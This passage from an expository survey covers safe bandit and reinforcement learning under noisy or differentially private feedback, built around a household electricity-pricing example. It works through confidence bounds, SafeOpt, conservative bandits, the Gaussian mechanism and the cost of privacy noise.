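# Safe bandit and reinforcement learning under noisy or privatised feedback

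## Learning within safety limits from noisy or private feedback

In safe bandit and reinforcement learning, a machine learning system repeatedly chooses actions and learns by trial and error which ones work well. It must stay within a safety limit whose exact position it does not know. It learns only from feedback, which is imperfect because measurements fluctuate. In some applications the feedback is also privatised, meaning that people deliberately add random noise to their own data so that nobody can infer much about them from what they report.

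Researchers have mostly studied safety limits and privacy noise separately. Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) combine the two in one algorithm in *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits*. Their opening example, electricity pricing, is convenient for learning the vocabulary.

### Prices for ten households

A coordinator sends price signals to ten households on the same stretch of network. In each round (say, each hour) household m receives an action xₘ, a short list of numbers such as the change in the evening price and the change in the night price. The household then uses more or less power than usual. Its response yₘ, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, follows

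yₘ = θₘᵀxₘ + ηₘ.

Here θₘ is a list of coefficients that describes how strongly household m reacts to each price, θₘᵀxₘ is the sum of the products of matching entries in θₘ and xₘ, and ηₘ is random fluctuation with an average of zero, caused by things like guests or a cold snap. The coordinator does not know θₘ. Suppose the network can carry a total response of at most 4. The coordinator must stay within that limit from the first hour, when it knows least about how households react to prices.

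The coordinator tries to maximise the reward. In the simplest case, it earns money on power sold, and the reward is the total expected response. The best safe prices then bring the expected load to exactly 4, so keeping the expected load lower out of caution reduces the reward.

A problem of this form is called a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, the learner picks an action and sees a noisy response to that action but not to the others. This problem is a linear bandit because the expected response is a linear function of the action.

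A bandit model does not include the effect of one action on the results of later ones. If the households own batteries, for example, they may charge them when the price is low at noon, which changes how they respond to a given evening price. A Markov decision process includes this effect by adding a state s, here the charge of the batteries. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), and the next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning here means learning to act in such a process by looking for a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state. A bandit is the special case with a single state. In a constrained Markov decision process, actions also have costs, and the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost below a budget.

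Regret measures how much the learner loses by having to learn at all. Over T rounds it is

R_T = Σₜ (expected reward of the best safe action − expected reward of the action taken in round t).

A coordinator that holds the expected load at 3.5 when 4 would be safe has a regret of 0.5 per round, or 500 after 1,000 rounds. Regret is measured against the best *safe* action, so rewards available only by breaking the limit don't count. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) require at least that the average regret per round, R_T/T, go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Total regret that grows like √T meets this requirement because the average shrinks like 1/√T, but regret that grows in proportion to T does not, because the average never shrinks.

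Before the first response arrives, the coordinator needs some actions that it already knows to be safe. These form the initial safe set. Both Amani and colleagues and Zibaie and colleagues obtain it from a bound S on the length of the unknown θ: since θᵀx can never exceed S times the length of x, short enough actions are safe whatever θ turns out to be. With S = 1, a signal of length 0.4 can raise a household's expected response by 0.4 at most, and ten such households by 4 at most. The coordinator can therefore start with signals of that size. (If the true S is 1.5, it cannot, and no amount of later cleverness repairs the first hour.)

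The safe set consists of the actions that truly satisfy the limit, but the learner is not given this set. It can only use the certified safe set, the part that it can prove safe from its data. The proof usually relies on a confidence set, which is a region around the estimate that contains the true θ with a stated probability.

### What "safe" can mean

"The load must stay below 4" sounds like one requirement. The literature contains at least four, and they permit quite different behaviour.

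| Requirement | In the household example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise, on the expected response | The expected total load is at most 4 in every round | A chance load of 4.3 when the expected load is 3.9 |
| On the realised cost | The actual total load is at most 4 in every round, or in all but a stated share of cases | Overloads only at the stated rate |
| On the total over time | The loads of T rounds add up to at most 4T | A load of 6 in one hour and 2 in the next |
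| Relative to a known baseline policy | After every round, total reward is at least (1 − α) times what the old tariff would have earned | Any load at all, as long as the reward holds up |

Amani et al. and Zibaie et al. both adopt the stage-wise requirement on the expected response and require it to hold with high probability over the whole run. A 95 per cent guarantee means that at most one run in twenty contains any violation, which is much stronger than 95 safe rounds out of every hundred.

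Engineers may well object that cables respond to actual loads, not expected ones. The difference between the two is sometimes small. Suppose the fluctuation of the total load is sub-Gaussian noise of scale R, meaning it has zero mean and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Then it exceeds a value u with probability at most exp(−u²/2R²), and a margin of R√(2 ln(1/p)) keeps the chance of an overload in any one round to at most p. For R = 0.3 and p = 0.01 the margin is about 0.91, so the coordinator would aim for an expected load of 3.09. If the fluctuation is Gaussian, no finite margin brings the chance to zero. Requiring the realised cost to stay within the limit in every round makes sense only where the noise is bounded.

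Budgets over time suit quantities that add up, such as money, fuel or emissions, but are a poor fit for a cable that burns out in the hour when the load is 6. The baseline requirement protects the coordinator's income more than the network. For example, with α = 0.1 and an old tariff that earned 2 per round, the new prices must have earned at least 180 after 100 rounds. Amani and colleagues also stress that under a budget or a baseline, the permitted actions depend on what has happened so far, so a cautious week can allow a risky day later, whereas under their stage-wise constraint the same actions are safe in every round, regardless of past caution.

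### Three ways for feedback to be wrong

Natural noise is the η in the response. Both papers make the standard assumption that η has mean zero whatever happened before and is sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that E[exp(λη)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every real number λ. The learner does not need the exact distribution of η, but it does need R or an upper bound on it, which somebody has to supply from experience.

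The household adds privacy noise to the noise already in its response y by drawing a random number h and sending u = y + h. It draws h independently of y and of everything that went before, from a mean-zero distribution that it can publish without weakening the protection. Statisticians rarely know the noise distribution this well. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, point out that the usual assumption of Gaussian errors is true by construction in their setting, and they use the known distribution to denoise outputs afterwards. A coordinator can therefore be more certain about the distribution of the privacy noise than about the weather.

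Adversarial corruption differs from privacy noise because someone, perhaps with full knowledge of the learner's past choices, alters the reports, and the alterations need not cancel out. If all ten meters report 0.2 too little, the coordinator underestimates the total by 2, so it steers for an expected load of 4 and gets 6. Averaging over enough rounds removes zero-mean noise, however large, but it leaves a constant bias in place and makes the coordinator more certain of the wrong answer. Results about privacy noise therefore have little bearing on tampered meters.

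### Differential privacy, and whom the household must trust

Hourly electricity use can reveal when people are at home and when they sleep. Deleting names from the records is weak protection. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which researchers used outside data to identify people in supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix film ratings and medical records.

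Differential privacy limits what any observer can infer, whatever else the observer knows. In words: the output of a computation must be almost equally likely whether it uses one person's true data or some other data in their place. In symbols, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every set E of possible outputs,

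P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller ε and δ mean stronger protection. With ε = 0.5 the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so an output that has a 10 per cent chance under D′ has at most a 16.5 per cent chance under D, plus δ. With ε = 5 the factor is 148, and the inequality rules out very little. The δ is a small allowance for outcomes where the factor alone fails to hold. (It has nothing to do with the failure probability of a safety guarantee, for which many papers use the same letter.)

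The definition allows learning about people in general. If the data show that households with electric heating cut back when evening prices rise, that conclusion applies to a household whether or not it took part. Zibaie and colleagues narrow the guarantee further, to the household's response in each round. They say explicitly that this is not the same as keeping the household's θₘ private, which would conflict with the coordinator's job of estimating θₘ.

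Where the noise enters decides whom the household has to trust.

In the local model, which Zibaie and colleagues use, the household has to trust only its own meter. The meter randomises each response before it leaves the house, so the coordinator receives only the randomised value u. The inequality has to hold for any two values y and y′ that the household might have had.

In the joint model the household trusts the coordinator with its raw data and wants protection from everybody else. Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, showed that applying ordinary differential privacy to the whole list of prices the coordinator sends out would be too strict for personalised decisions. In a contextual bandit, each user arrives with some information, such as a search query, on which the best action depends. Ordinary differential privacy would force the learner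 to choose nearly the same way whatever the query, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. Joint differential privacy applies the inequality only to the actions that everyone else receives, and exempts the user's own action, which only that user sees. Household 7 may get a price that reflects its own habits, but the prices of the other nine must hardly depend on those habits, so the nine learn little about them even if they share their prices with each other.

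The shuffled model lies between these two. Each household adds some noise to its data and sends the result to a shuffler, which puts a whole batch of messages into random order and passes them on. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) proposed this model for bandits because it requires less trust than a central server and loses less performance than the local model. Households must trust the shuffler to mix the messages honestly, but they need not trust the coordinator. Because shuffling hides which household sent each message, each household can add less noise than in the local model for the same protection. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) notes that a shuffled guarantee also implies a joint one.

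Shuffling works well when all users share one unknown parameter, because the learner can use a report without knowing whose it is. It is less suited to the ten households, because each has its own θₘ and a coordinator that receives ten anonymous reports cannot tell which household reacted to which price. Local noise hides the values but leaves each report linked to its household.

The models also differ in what counts as a person's data, so the same ε can give different guarantees in different papers. Sarmasarkar protects both the context and the reward, whereas Zibaie and colleagues protect only the response, because the coordinator chose the price and so already knows it.

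### How much noise the Gaussian mechanism adds

A common way to meet the inequality is the Gaussian mechanism: add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Δ is the sensitivity, the largest change in the true output that one person's data can cause. A single household's response lies between −1 and 1, so Δ = 2. Take ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Then 1.25/δ is 125,000, its natural logarithm is 11.74, the square root of twice that is 4.84, and

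σ = (2/0.5) × 4.84 ≈ 19.4.

The actual response always lies between −1 and 1, but a household whose load rose by 0.3 might report 25.1 one hour and −11.8 the next.

That much noise is enough because the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely a given report is under one true response than under another, rarely exceeds ε = 0.5. Balle and Wang recall that for Gaussian noise the privacy loss is also Gaussian, with mean Δ²/2σ² and variance Δ²/σ². In the example, the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.103, so ε is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. The loss exceeds ε less than once in a million reports, well within the allowance of one in 100,000.

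The formula is in fact wasteful here. Balle and Wang derived the exact condition that σ has to satisfy:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Solving it numerically for the same ε and δ gives σ ≈ 14.1, with roughly half the variance and the same protection.

The classical theorem covers only ε below 1, and its formula fails when ε is large. Balle and Wang proved that the necessary noise then shrinks like 1/√ε, while the formula shrinks like 1/ε and so eventually prescribes too little. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives the household σ ≈ 0.97, which makes the left side of the exact condition about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice δ. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists a dozen papers that used the classical formulas at values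 of ε and δ where the promised privacy fails. Zibaie and colleagues also state the formula for ε > 0 without the upper limit. This doesn't undermine their safety argument, which only requires σ to be known, but anyone who runs their algorithm with a large ε should calibrate the noise by the exact condition.

With privacy noise of σ = 19.4, the learner must wait for many more reports, because the error of an average falls only with the square root of their number. Suppose it needs to estimate one household's mean response to a fixed price to within a standard error of 0.1. If the natural noise has a standard deviation of 1, this takes 100 reports without the privacy noise and about 37,700 with it. The ε of 0.5 applies to a single report, and how much protection remains after 37,700 reports is a separate problem.

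Cutting the reports off at −1 and 1, the limits of the true responses, would keep them private, because nothing computed from a private report can make it less private. But the noise would no longer average to zero. Nearly every report would land on one of the two end points, and a household with a true response of 0.5 would report about 0.02 on average. A coordinator that took such averages at face value would conclude that its prices had almost no effect and keep raising the load.

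Privacy noise changes the report but not the load if it is not truncated. The household that sends 25.1 still draws only 0.3 more than usual, so the noise can overload a cable only through its effect on the coordinator's estimates. A coordinator that treated the reports as ordinary meter readings with R = 1 would use confidence intervals that are far too narrow and might certify unsafe prices. If it knows σ, it can allow for the noise, keep a wider margin and learn for longer. Zibaie and colleagues describe the main effect of local privacy as lower confidence about each household and therefore additional regret. Their claim concerns one algorithm for linear bandits, with noise that behaves as assumed. The general question is whether privacy noise endangers safety or only slows learning.

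## 2010 to 2017: confidence bounds and the first safe exploration methods

The coordinator can certify a price only if it knows how far its estimate of a household's reaction may be from the truth. Textbook regression supplies confidence intervals, but they assume that all the prices were fixed in advance. A bandit learner chooses each price based on earlier responses. If a household happens to respond weakly on Monday, the coordinator may try a higher price on Tuesday, so Tuesday's price depends on Monday's noise. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) pointed out that several earlier papers had handled this dependence incorrectly, and proved a bound that allows for it.

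### The least-squares confidence set

After t rounds the learner estimates θ by regularised least squares:

θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ xₛyₛ, with Vₜ = νI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ,

where both sums run over the rounds so far. The matrix Vₜ records how much the learner has tried each direction, for example evening prices as against night prices. The constant ν > 0 makes the matrix invertible from the start, at the cost of pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. Write ‖a‖_V for √(aᵀVa). With probability at least 1 − δ′, the true θ satisfies the following inequality in every round:

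‖θ̂ₜ − θ‖_Vₜ ≤ βₜ = R√(d log((1 + tK²/ν)/δ′)) + S√ν.

Here R is the sub-Gaussian scale of the noise, d is the number of entries in an action, K is the maximum length of an action, S is the known bound on the length of θ, and δ′ is the probability that the inequality ever fails. All logarithms are natural. The first term of the radius βₜ accounts for noise, and the second accounts for the pull towards zero.

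The θ that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in the directions that the learner has tried often. For any single action x it follows that

|xᵀθ̂ₜ − xᵀθ| ≤ βₜ · √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x).

Suppose the coordinator spends 1,000 hours on signals it already knew to be safe, 500 with an evening price of 0.4 and 500 with a night price of 0.4, with R = 0.5, d = 2, K = 0.4 and S = ν = 1. Each of the ten households has its own confidence set, so setting δ′ = 0.005 for each keeps the total failure probability to at most 5 per cent. The radius is then 0.5 × √(2 × 10.38) + 1 ≈ 3.28, and each diagonal entry of Vₜ is 1 + 500 × 0.16 = 81. For an evening price of 0.6, each household's expected response is known to within 3.28 × 0.6/√81 ≈ 0.22. If the estimated coefficient is 0.3, the estimated response is 0.18 and the upper end of the interval is 0.40. Ten such households add at most 3.99,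 just within the limit of 4, whereas at the start the coordinator had to assume they could add 6.

### Why the bound survives adaptive choices

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and plays only games with no expected profit. His expected wealth when he stops is at most 1 unit, however he chooses his stakes and when to stop, so his chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20.

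Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues construct such a fortune from the noise. For a fixed vector v, it starts at 1, and round s multiplies it by

exp(ηₛvᵀxₛ/R − (vᵀxₛ)²/2).

By the definition of sub-Gaussian noise, the expected value of exp(ηₛvᵀxₛ/R) is at most exp((vᵀxₛ)²/2), and the second term in the exponent cancels exactly this, so the game has no expected profit. The learner must choose xₛ before it sees ηₛ, but xₛ can depend on earlier rounds in any way, so the argument also holds for adaptive choices.

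One v tests the noise in one direction only. To cover all directions, the proof averages the fortune over vectors v drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance I/ν. The average still has an expected value of at most 1, and the integral has a closed form:

√(det(νI)/det Vₜ) · exp(‖Zₜ‖²/2R²), with Zₜ = Σₛ ηₛxₛ,

where the norm of Zₜ is the one weighted by Vₜ⁻¹. (Weighting the noise by a matrix built from the same actions gives the bound its name, "self-normalised".) As long as the fortune stays below 1/δ′, the accumulated noise obeys

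‖Zₜ‖ ≤ R√(2 log(√(det Vₜ/det(νI))/δ′)).

The estimation error is Vₜ⁻¹(Zₜ − νθ), so its size is at most this quantity plus S√ν. The determinant of Vₜ is at most (ν + tK²/d)ᵈ, which gives the simpler radius above.

To cover all rounds at once, suppose the gambler stops in the first round in which the bound fails. If the bound ever fails, he stops with at least 1/δ′ units, which happens with probability at most δ′. Dividing δ′ among the rounds and adding up the chances of failure also covers all rounds, but it makes the radius larger by a logarithmic factor.

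The last simplification holds only with at least two prices. With one price, the proof gives R√(log(Vₜ/ν) + 2 log(1/δ′)) + S√ν. The short formula includes log(1/δ′) only once and is too small, so a coordinator with one price needs the longer form.

With the household numbers, these refinements reduce the radius from about 92 to 3.28. The larger figure comes from the radius that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote for ConfidenceBall, a 2008 algorithm by Dani and colleagues. After 1,000 rounds, the older bound would still have been less informative than what the coordinator knew at the start.

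Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed their algorithm, OFUL, for high reward rather than safety. In each round, OFUL assumes that θ is the member of the confidence set that allows the highest reward, and plays the best action for that θ. This optimism leads the learner to try uncertain actions, and it keeps regret to about d√T up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with two-dimensional actions, OFUL had much lower regret than ConfidenceBall. Ensuring safety requires using the same set pessimistically. Later algorithms such as Safe-LUCB therefore treat an action as safe only if it respects the limit for every θ in the set.

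### Gaussian processes: the same idea for curves

Many responses are not linear; a household, for example, may ignore small price changes and react sharply to larger ones. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, treated the unknown response f as a smooth function of the action. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at x and x′. For example, the squared exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²) makes the values at nearby actions strongly correlated and those at distant actions almost independent, where l sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

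Given noisy values y at the actions tried so far, the standard formulas for Gaussians produce an estimate μₜ(x) and a posterior standard deviation sₜ(x) for every action:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y,

sₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x).

G contains the kernel values between all pairs of tried actions, kₜ(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tried action, and λ is the model's assumed noise variance. With λ = 1 and k(x, x) = 1, n observations at a single point reduce the variance there from 1 to 1/(1 + n). They also reduce the variance at nearby points by a smaller amount, so the learner learns something about prices it has never set.

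The confidence bound does not require that nature really drew f from a Gaussian process. It requires a bound B on the RKHS norm, a measure of the size and roughness of f relative to the kernel (whether anybody can supply a trustworthy B became a subject of dispute later). Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ′, for all actions and all rounds at once,

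|μₜ₋₁(x) − f(x)| ≤ (B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ′)))) · sₜ₋₁(x).

This bound has the same form as the linear one, with B in place of S√ν. The maximum information gain γₜ replaces the dimension d, and is the most that any t observations could reveal about f. It grows only like a power of log t for the squared exponential kernel, and like d log t for a linear kernel. The proof again uses a gambler's fortune that is not expected to grow, but averaging over vectors no longer suffices when functions have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so Chowdhury and Gopalan average over random functions.

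Srinivas and colleagues had already proved a bound of this kind, but with the multiplier √(2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ′)), where B bounds the squared norm. With B = 1, γₜ = 10, t = 1,000 and δ′ = 0.05, their multiplier is about 1,700, while that of Chowdhury and Gopalan is 3.6 with R = 0.5. Since a function with B = 1 stays between −1 and 1 under these kernels, the older interval adds no information until the posterior standard deviation falls below about 0.0006. The older theorem also requires bounded noise, while the newer one covers any sub-Gaussian noise, which is important when Gaussian noise is added for privacy.

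Both papers used their bounds to find high rewards. GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound, even if a disastrously low reward from that action is just as plausible.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used the lower ends of the same intervals to avoid unsafe actions. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the action with the highest f(x) but may only try actions with f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, which aims to produce strong muscle activity. Settings that produce too little are often painful and set back rehabilitation.

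SafeOpt needs a finite list of possible actions and a safe seed, which is an initial set of one or more safe actions. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. Each round then goes as follows.

1. *Compute the bounds.* For each action, SafeOpt intersects the new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so intervals can only shrink. This yields a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x).
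2. *Extend the certified safe set.* An action x′ joins the set if some certified action x satisfies ℓ(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h. Even if f is as low as possible at x and falls as steeply as possible on the way, x′ is still safe.
3. *Find the expanders.* These are the certified actions x for which u(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ not yet certified. If f(x) turned out to be as high as it might be, the safe set would grow.
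4. *Find the maximisers.* These are the certified actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so that they could still be optimal.
5. *Try the most uncertain one.* Among all expanders and maximisers, SafeOpt picks the action with the widest interval, observes a noisy value and starts again.

For example, let h = 0.5 and L = 2, and suppose the interval for setting 0.3 runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The lower bound certifies settings within (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15 of 0.3, so the certified range is 0.15 to 0.45. The upper bound would certify settings up to 0.65, so setting 0.3 is an expander. If further trials narrow its interval to 0.95–1.05, the certified range extends to 0.525. A setting with an interval of 0.6 to 0.75 is then no longer a maximiser, because its upper bound is below the lower bound for setting 0.3. SafeOpt will try it again only if that could expand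 the safe set.

SafeOpt's use of expanders distinguishes it from a simpler method that Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB, which always plays the certified action with the highest upper bound. Safe-UCB can get stuck on a local peak because its rule does not favour low-reward actions at the edge of the safe set, even when a much higher peak lies beyond. For this reason, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value in simulations on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each.

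Sui and colleagues proved two things that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ′. Every action that SafeOpt tries is safe. And after a finite number of rounds, the action with the best lower bound is within ε of the best action that the learner could ever certify from the seed if it knew f to within ε. The number of rounds t must be large enough that

t/(βₜγₜ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of actions reachable from the seed under perfect knowledge, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and βₜ is the square of the multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many rounds.

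SafeOpt can miss the best safe action because it never reaches a safe region that lies beyond unsafe settings. Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm with the same knowledge could certify that region as safe. The theorem also doesn't limit the regret during learning. SafeOpt searches for one good setting. The later SGP-UCB algorithm, from *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, adapts GP-UCB to safety constraints in every round.

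The experiments on real data used existing records. For film recommendations, Sui and colleagues used ratings by 943 people and set the threshold at the average rating. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, GP-UCB's fourth suggestion fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four all stayed above it. SafeOpt did make unsafe suggestions over longer runs, but very rarely. The spinal cord data came from 351 stimulations of injured rats, and GP-UCB soon chose unsafe settings there too. In the same year, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) built on SafeOpt to tune the flight controllers of small drones, starting from one set of controller parameters known to be safe.

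Users of SafeOpt have to choose L, and if they set it too low, the algorithm can certify unsafe actions. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this kind for adding such a critical parameter and for needing a finite grid of actions. Sui and colleagues had anticipated the first criticism, noting that one can drop L in practice and certify an action directly when its own lower bound is above h.

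### Conservative bandits: falling back on the old policy

A company testing new prices may worry less about revenue in any single hour than about earning less overall than it would have at its old prices. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a learner that must keep its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times, not just at the end. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the problem to linear rewards. Both require the learner's total expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's.

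*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the common method. The learner first uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose a candidate action. It then checks whether the constraint would still hold if the action's reward were only its lower confidence bound. If so, it plays that action, and otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose the old tariff earns 2 per round and α = 0.1, so each round on it adds 0.2 to a reserve. If a new price might earn nothing, trying it once could leave the coordinator 1.8 short of what the constraint requires for that round, so the coordinator must first spend nine rounds on the old tariff. It can try the new price in the tenth round because, even in the worst case, it will have earned 18, which is exactly 90 per cent of 20. As data come in and the lower bound on the new price's earnings rises above zero, each trial uses less of the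 reserve. Once the lower bound reaches 1.8, the coordinator no longer needs the reserve.

This caution adds little regret in the long run. In *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019), where the learner picks several items at once, the constraint adds a term to the regret bound that grows only like log T, while the main term grows roughly like √T. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that their algorithm is nearly optimal when rewards are random. When an adversary sets the rewards, the constraint appears to add more regret, at least for the algorithm they analysed.

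Later papers changed the constraint on the learner. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner collects instead of their expected values. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward, which is close to the stage-wise limit on the cable. In a problem with states, falling back on the baseline may not help, because a bad policy can lead to states from which the baseline itself performs poorly (*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*).

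### What privacy noise does to the bounds

All these methods depend on confidence intervals, so the effect of privacy noise on safety comes down to its effect on the intervals. A household with a private meter sends

u = y + h = θᵀx + (η + h),

where h is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The learner faces the same regression problem as before, with η + h as the noise. Because the meter draws h independently, the expectation of a product splits into a product of expectations, and for every real number λ

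E[exp(λ(η + h))] = E[exp(λη)] · E[exp(λh)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) · exp(λ²σ²/2) = exp(λ²(R² + σ²)/2).

The combined noise is therefore sub-Gaussian with scale √(R² + σ²), whatever happened in earlier rounds. The proofs by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues and by Chowdhury and Gopalan use no other property of the noise. Both theorems still hold, with the same failure probability δ′, if the learner replaces R with √(R² + σ²).

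For the household, R = 0.5 and σ = 19.4 give a scale of 19.4, since the natural noise adds almost nothing. The noise part of every interval becomes about 39 times as wide.

Suppose the coordinator wants to estimate how one household reacts to a single price, to within ±0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. It sends that household the price 0.5 in every round and divides the average of n reports by 0.5. With S = 1, the other nine households can each receive up to 0.38 without endangering the limit. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation R, the interval has a half-width of 1.96R/(0.5√n), which equals 0.1 when n = (39.2R)². Without privacy the coordinator needs about 384 reports, or 16 days of hourly prices. With privacy it needs about 577,000 (calculated with the unrounded σ of 19.38), or 66 years. Calibrating the noise by the exact condition of Balle and Wang lowers σ to about 14.1 and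 the number of reports to about 306,000.

Those counts are for an interval that the coordinator computes once, after a number of reports fixed in advance. A safety guarantee has to hold in every round, which takes more data:

| Household with R = 0.5 | Without privacy | With σ = 19.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise in the bounds | 0.5 | 19.4 |
| Radius βₜ after 1,000 rounds with two prices, as above | 3.3 | 89 |
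| Multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan for B = 1, γ = 10, δ′ = 0.05 | 3.6 | 104 |
| Reports for ±0.1 at 95 per cent, computed once | 384 | 577,000 |
| Reports for ±0.1 at 95 per cent, valid in every round (ν = S = 1) | about 3,100 | about 3 million |

The radius grows by a factor of 27 and not 39, because the term S√ν has nothing to do with noise.

With a radius of 89, the coordinator knows the response to an evening price of 0.6 only to within about ±6 after its first 1,000 hours, although it knew from the start that this response could not exceed 0.6. It cannot yet use the data to show that any new price is safe. On the same schedule, the data will not improve on the initial bound until there are about 147,000 reports, which will take nearly 17 years. Until then the coordinator stays with its starting prices. If all ten households react to the evening price with a coefficient of 0.3, a signal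 of 0.4 produces an expected load of 1.2 where 4 would be safe, so the regret is 2.8 in every round. The wider intervals slow learning but preserve the safety guarantee, so the cable is as safe as it would be without privacy.

The same is true of SafeOpt after one change. Its theorem uses the multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues, which assumes bounded noise, and Gaussian privacy noise is unbounded. Using the multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan with the larger noise scale restores the theorem's safety guarantee, because that guarantee depends only on correct intervals, a safe seed and a correct L. SafeOpt would then take far longer to certify its first new action.

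A conservative learner depends less on its data. If rewards cannot be negative, the coordinator in the example above can run one trial in every ten rounds, however noisy the reports are, because it builds its reserve from the known income of the old tariff. Privacy noise cannot stop these trials, but it delays the point at which the coordinator is confident enough in a new price to use it more often. A learner under a stage-wise limit has no reserve to draw on, and wide confidence intervals can confine it to its initial safe set until they narrow.

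### A learner that ignores the added noise

The opposite mistake is to treat the private reports as ordinary meter readings and keep R = 0.5. After 384 reports, the coordinator then calculates a nominal 95 per cent interval of ±0.1 around its estimate of the household's slope, while the true standard error is about 2. The interval covers the true slope only if a standard Gaussian variable falls within 1.96 × 0.5/19.4 ≈ 0.05 of zero, which happens about 4 per cent of the time.

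More data do not help, because the interval and the actual error shrink at the same rate. After 38,400 reports the coordinator's interval has narrowed to ±0.01, but it still covers the true slope only about 4 per cent of the time. In about 48 per cent of cases the true slope lies above the interval, which is dangerous because the coordinator then underestimates the load.

A coordinator that knows σ can avoid this mistake but may still be wrong about the natural scale R. Large privacy noise makes an error in R matter less. Suppose the coordinator sets R to 0.5 when it is really 1. Without privacy, its intervals are half as wide as they should be, and nominal 95 per cent intervals cover the truth about 67 per cent of the time. With privacy, it uses a scale of 19.39 when the correct one is 19.41, and the coverage stays at 95 per cent.

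## 2015 to 2026: what privacy costs a bandit learner

If a household randomises its own reports, the coordinator needs about 1,500 times as many to reach the same accuracy. If the household trusts the coordinator with its true responses, it can get the same protection against everybody else with far fewer reports. The difference is easiest to see in learners that only maximise reward and have no safety limit.

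### Private running sums

To estimate an average, a learner needs the running sum of the responses in every round. If a trusted coordinator adds fresh noise to each sum, an observer could average the noise away, because the first response is part of every later sum. Two groups published a better method, the binary tree, in 2010.

For eight responses, the coordinator stores each one, the sums of the four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), the sums of the first four and last four, and the sum of all eight. It adds noise to each of these 15 numbers only once. The sum of the first seven responses is then the stored sum of responses 1 to 4, plus that of 5 and 6, plus response 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven. The third response affects only four stored numbers: its own value and the sums of responses 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8.

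For 10,000 responses the tree has 15 levels, so one response affects at most 15 stored sums. It can change each by at most 2, so the list of sums changes by a Euclidean distance of at most 2√15. With this sensitivity and the usual ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 19.4 × √15 ≈ 75 to each stored sum. Since 10,000 = 8,192 + 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 16, the running sum combines five stored sums, and its noise has a standard deviation of 75 × √5 ≈ 168. With local noise, the running sum contains 10,000 noise terms, and the standard deviation is 19.4 × √10,000 ≈ 1,940.

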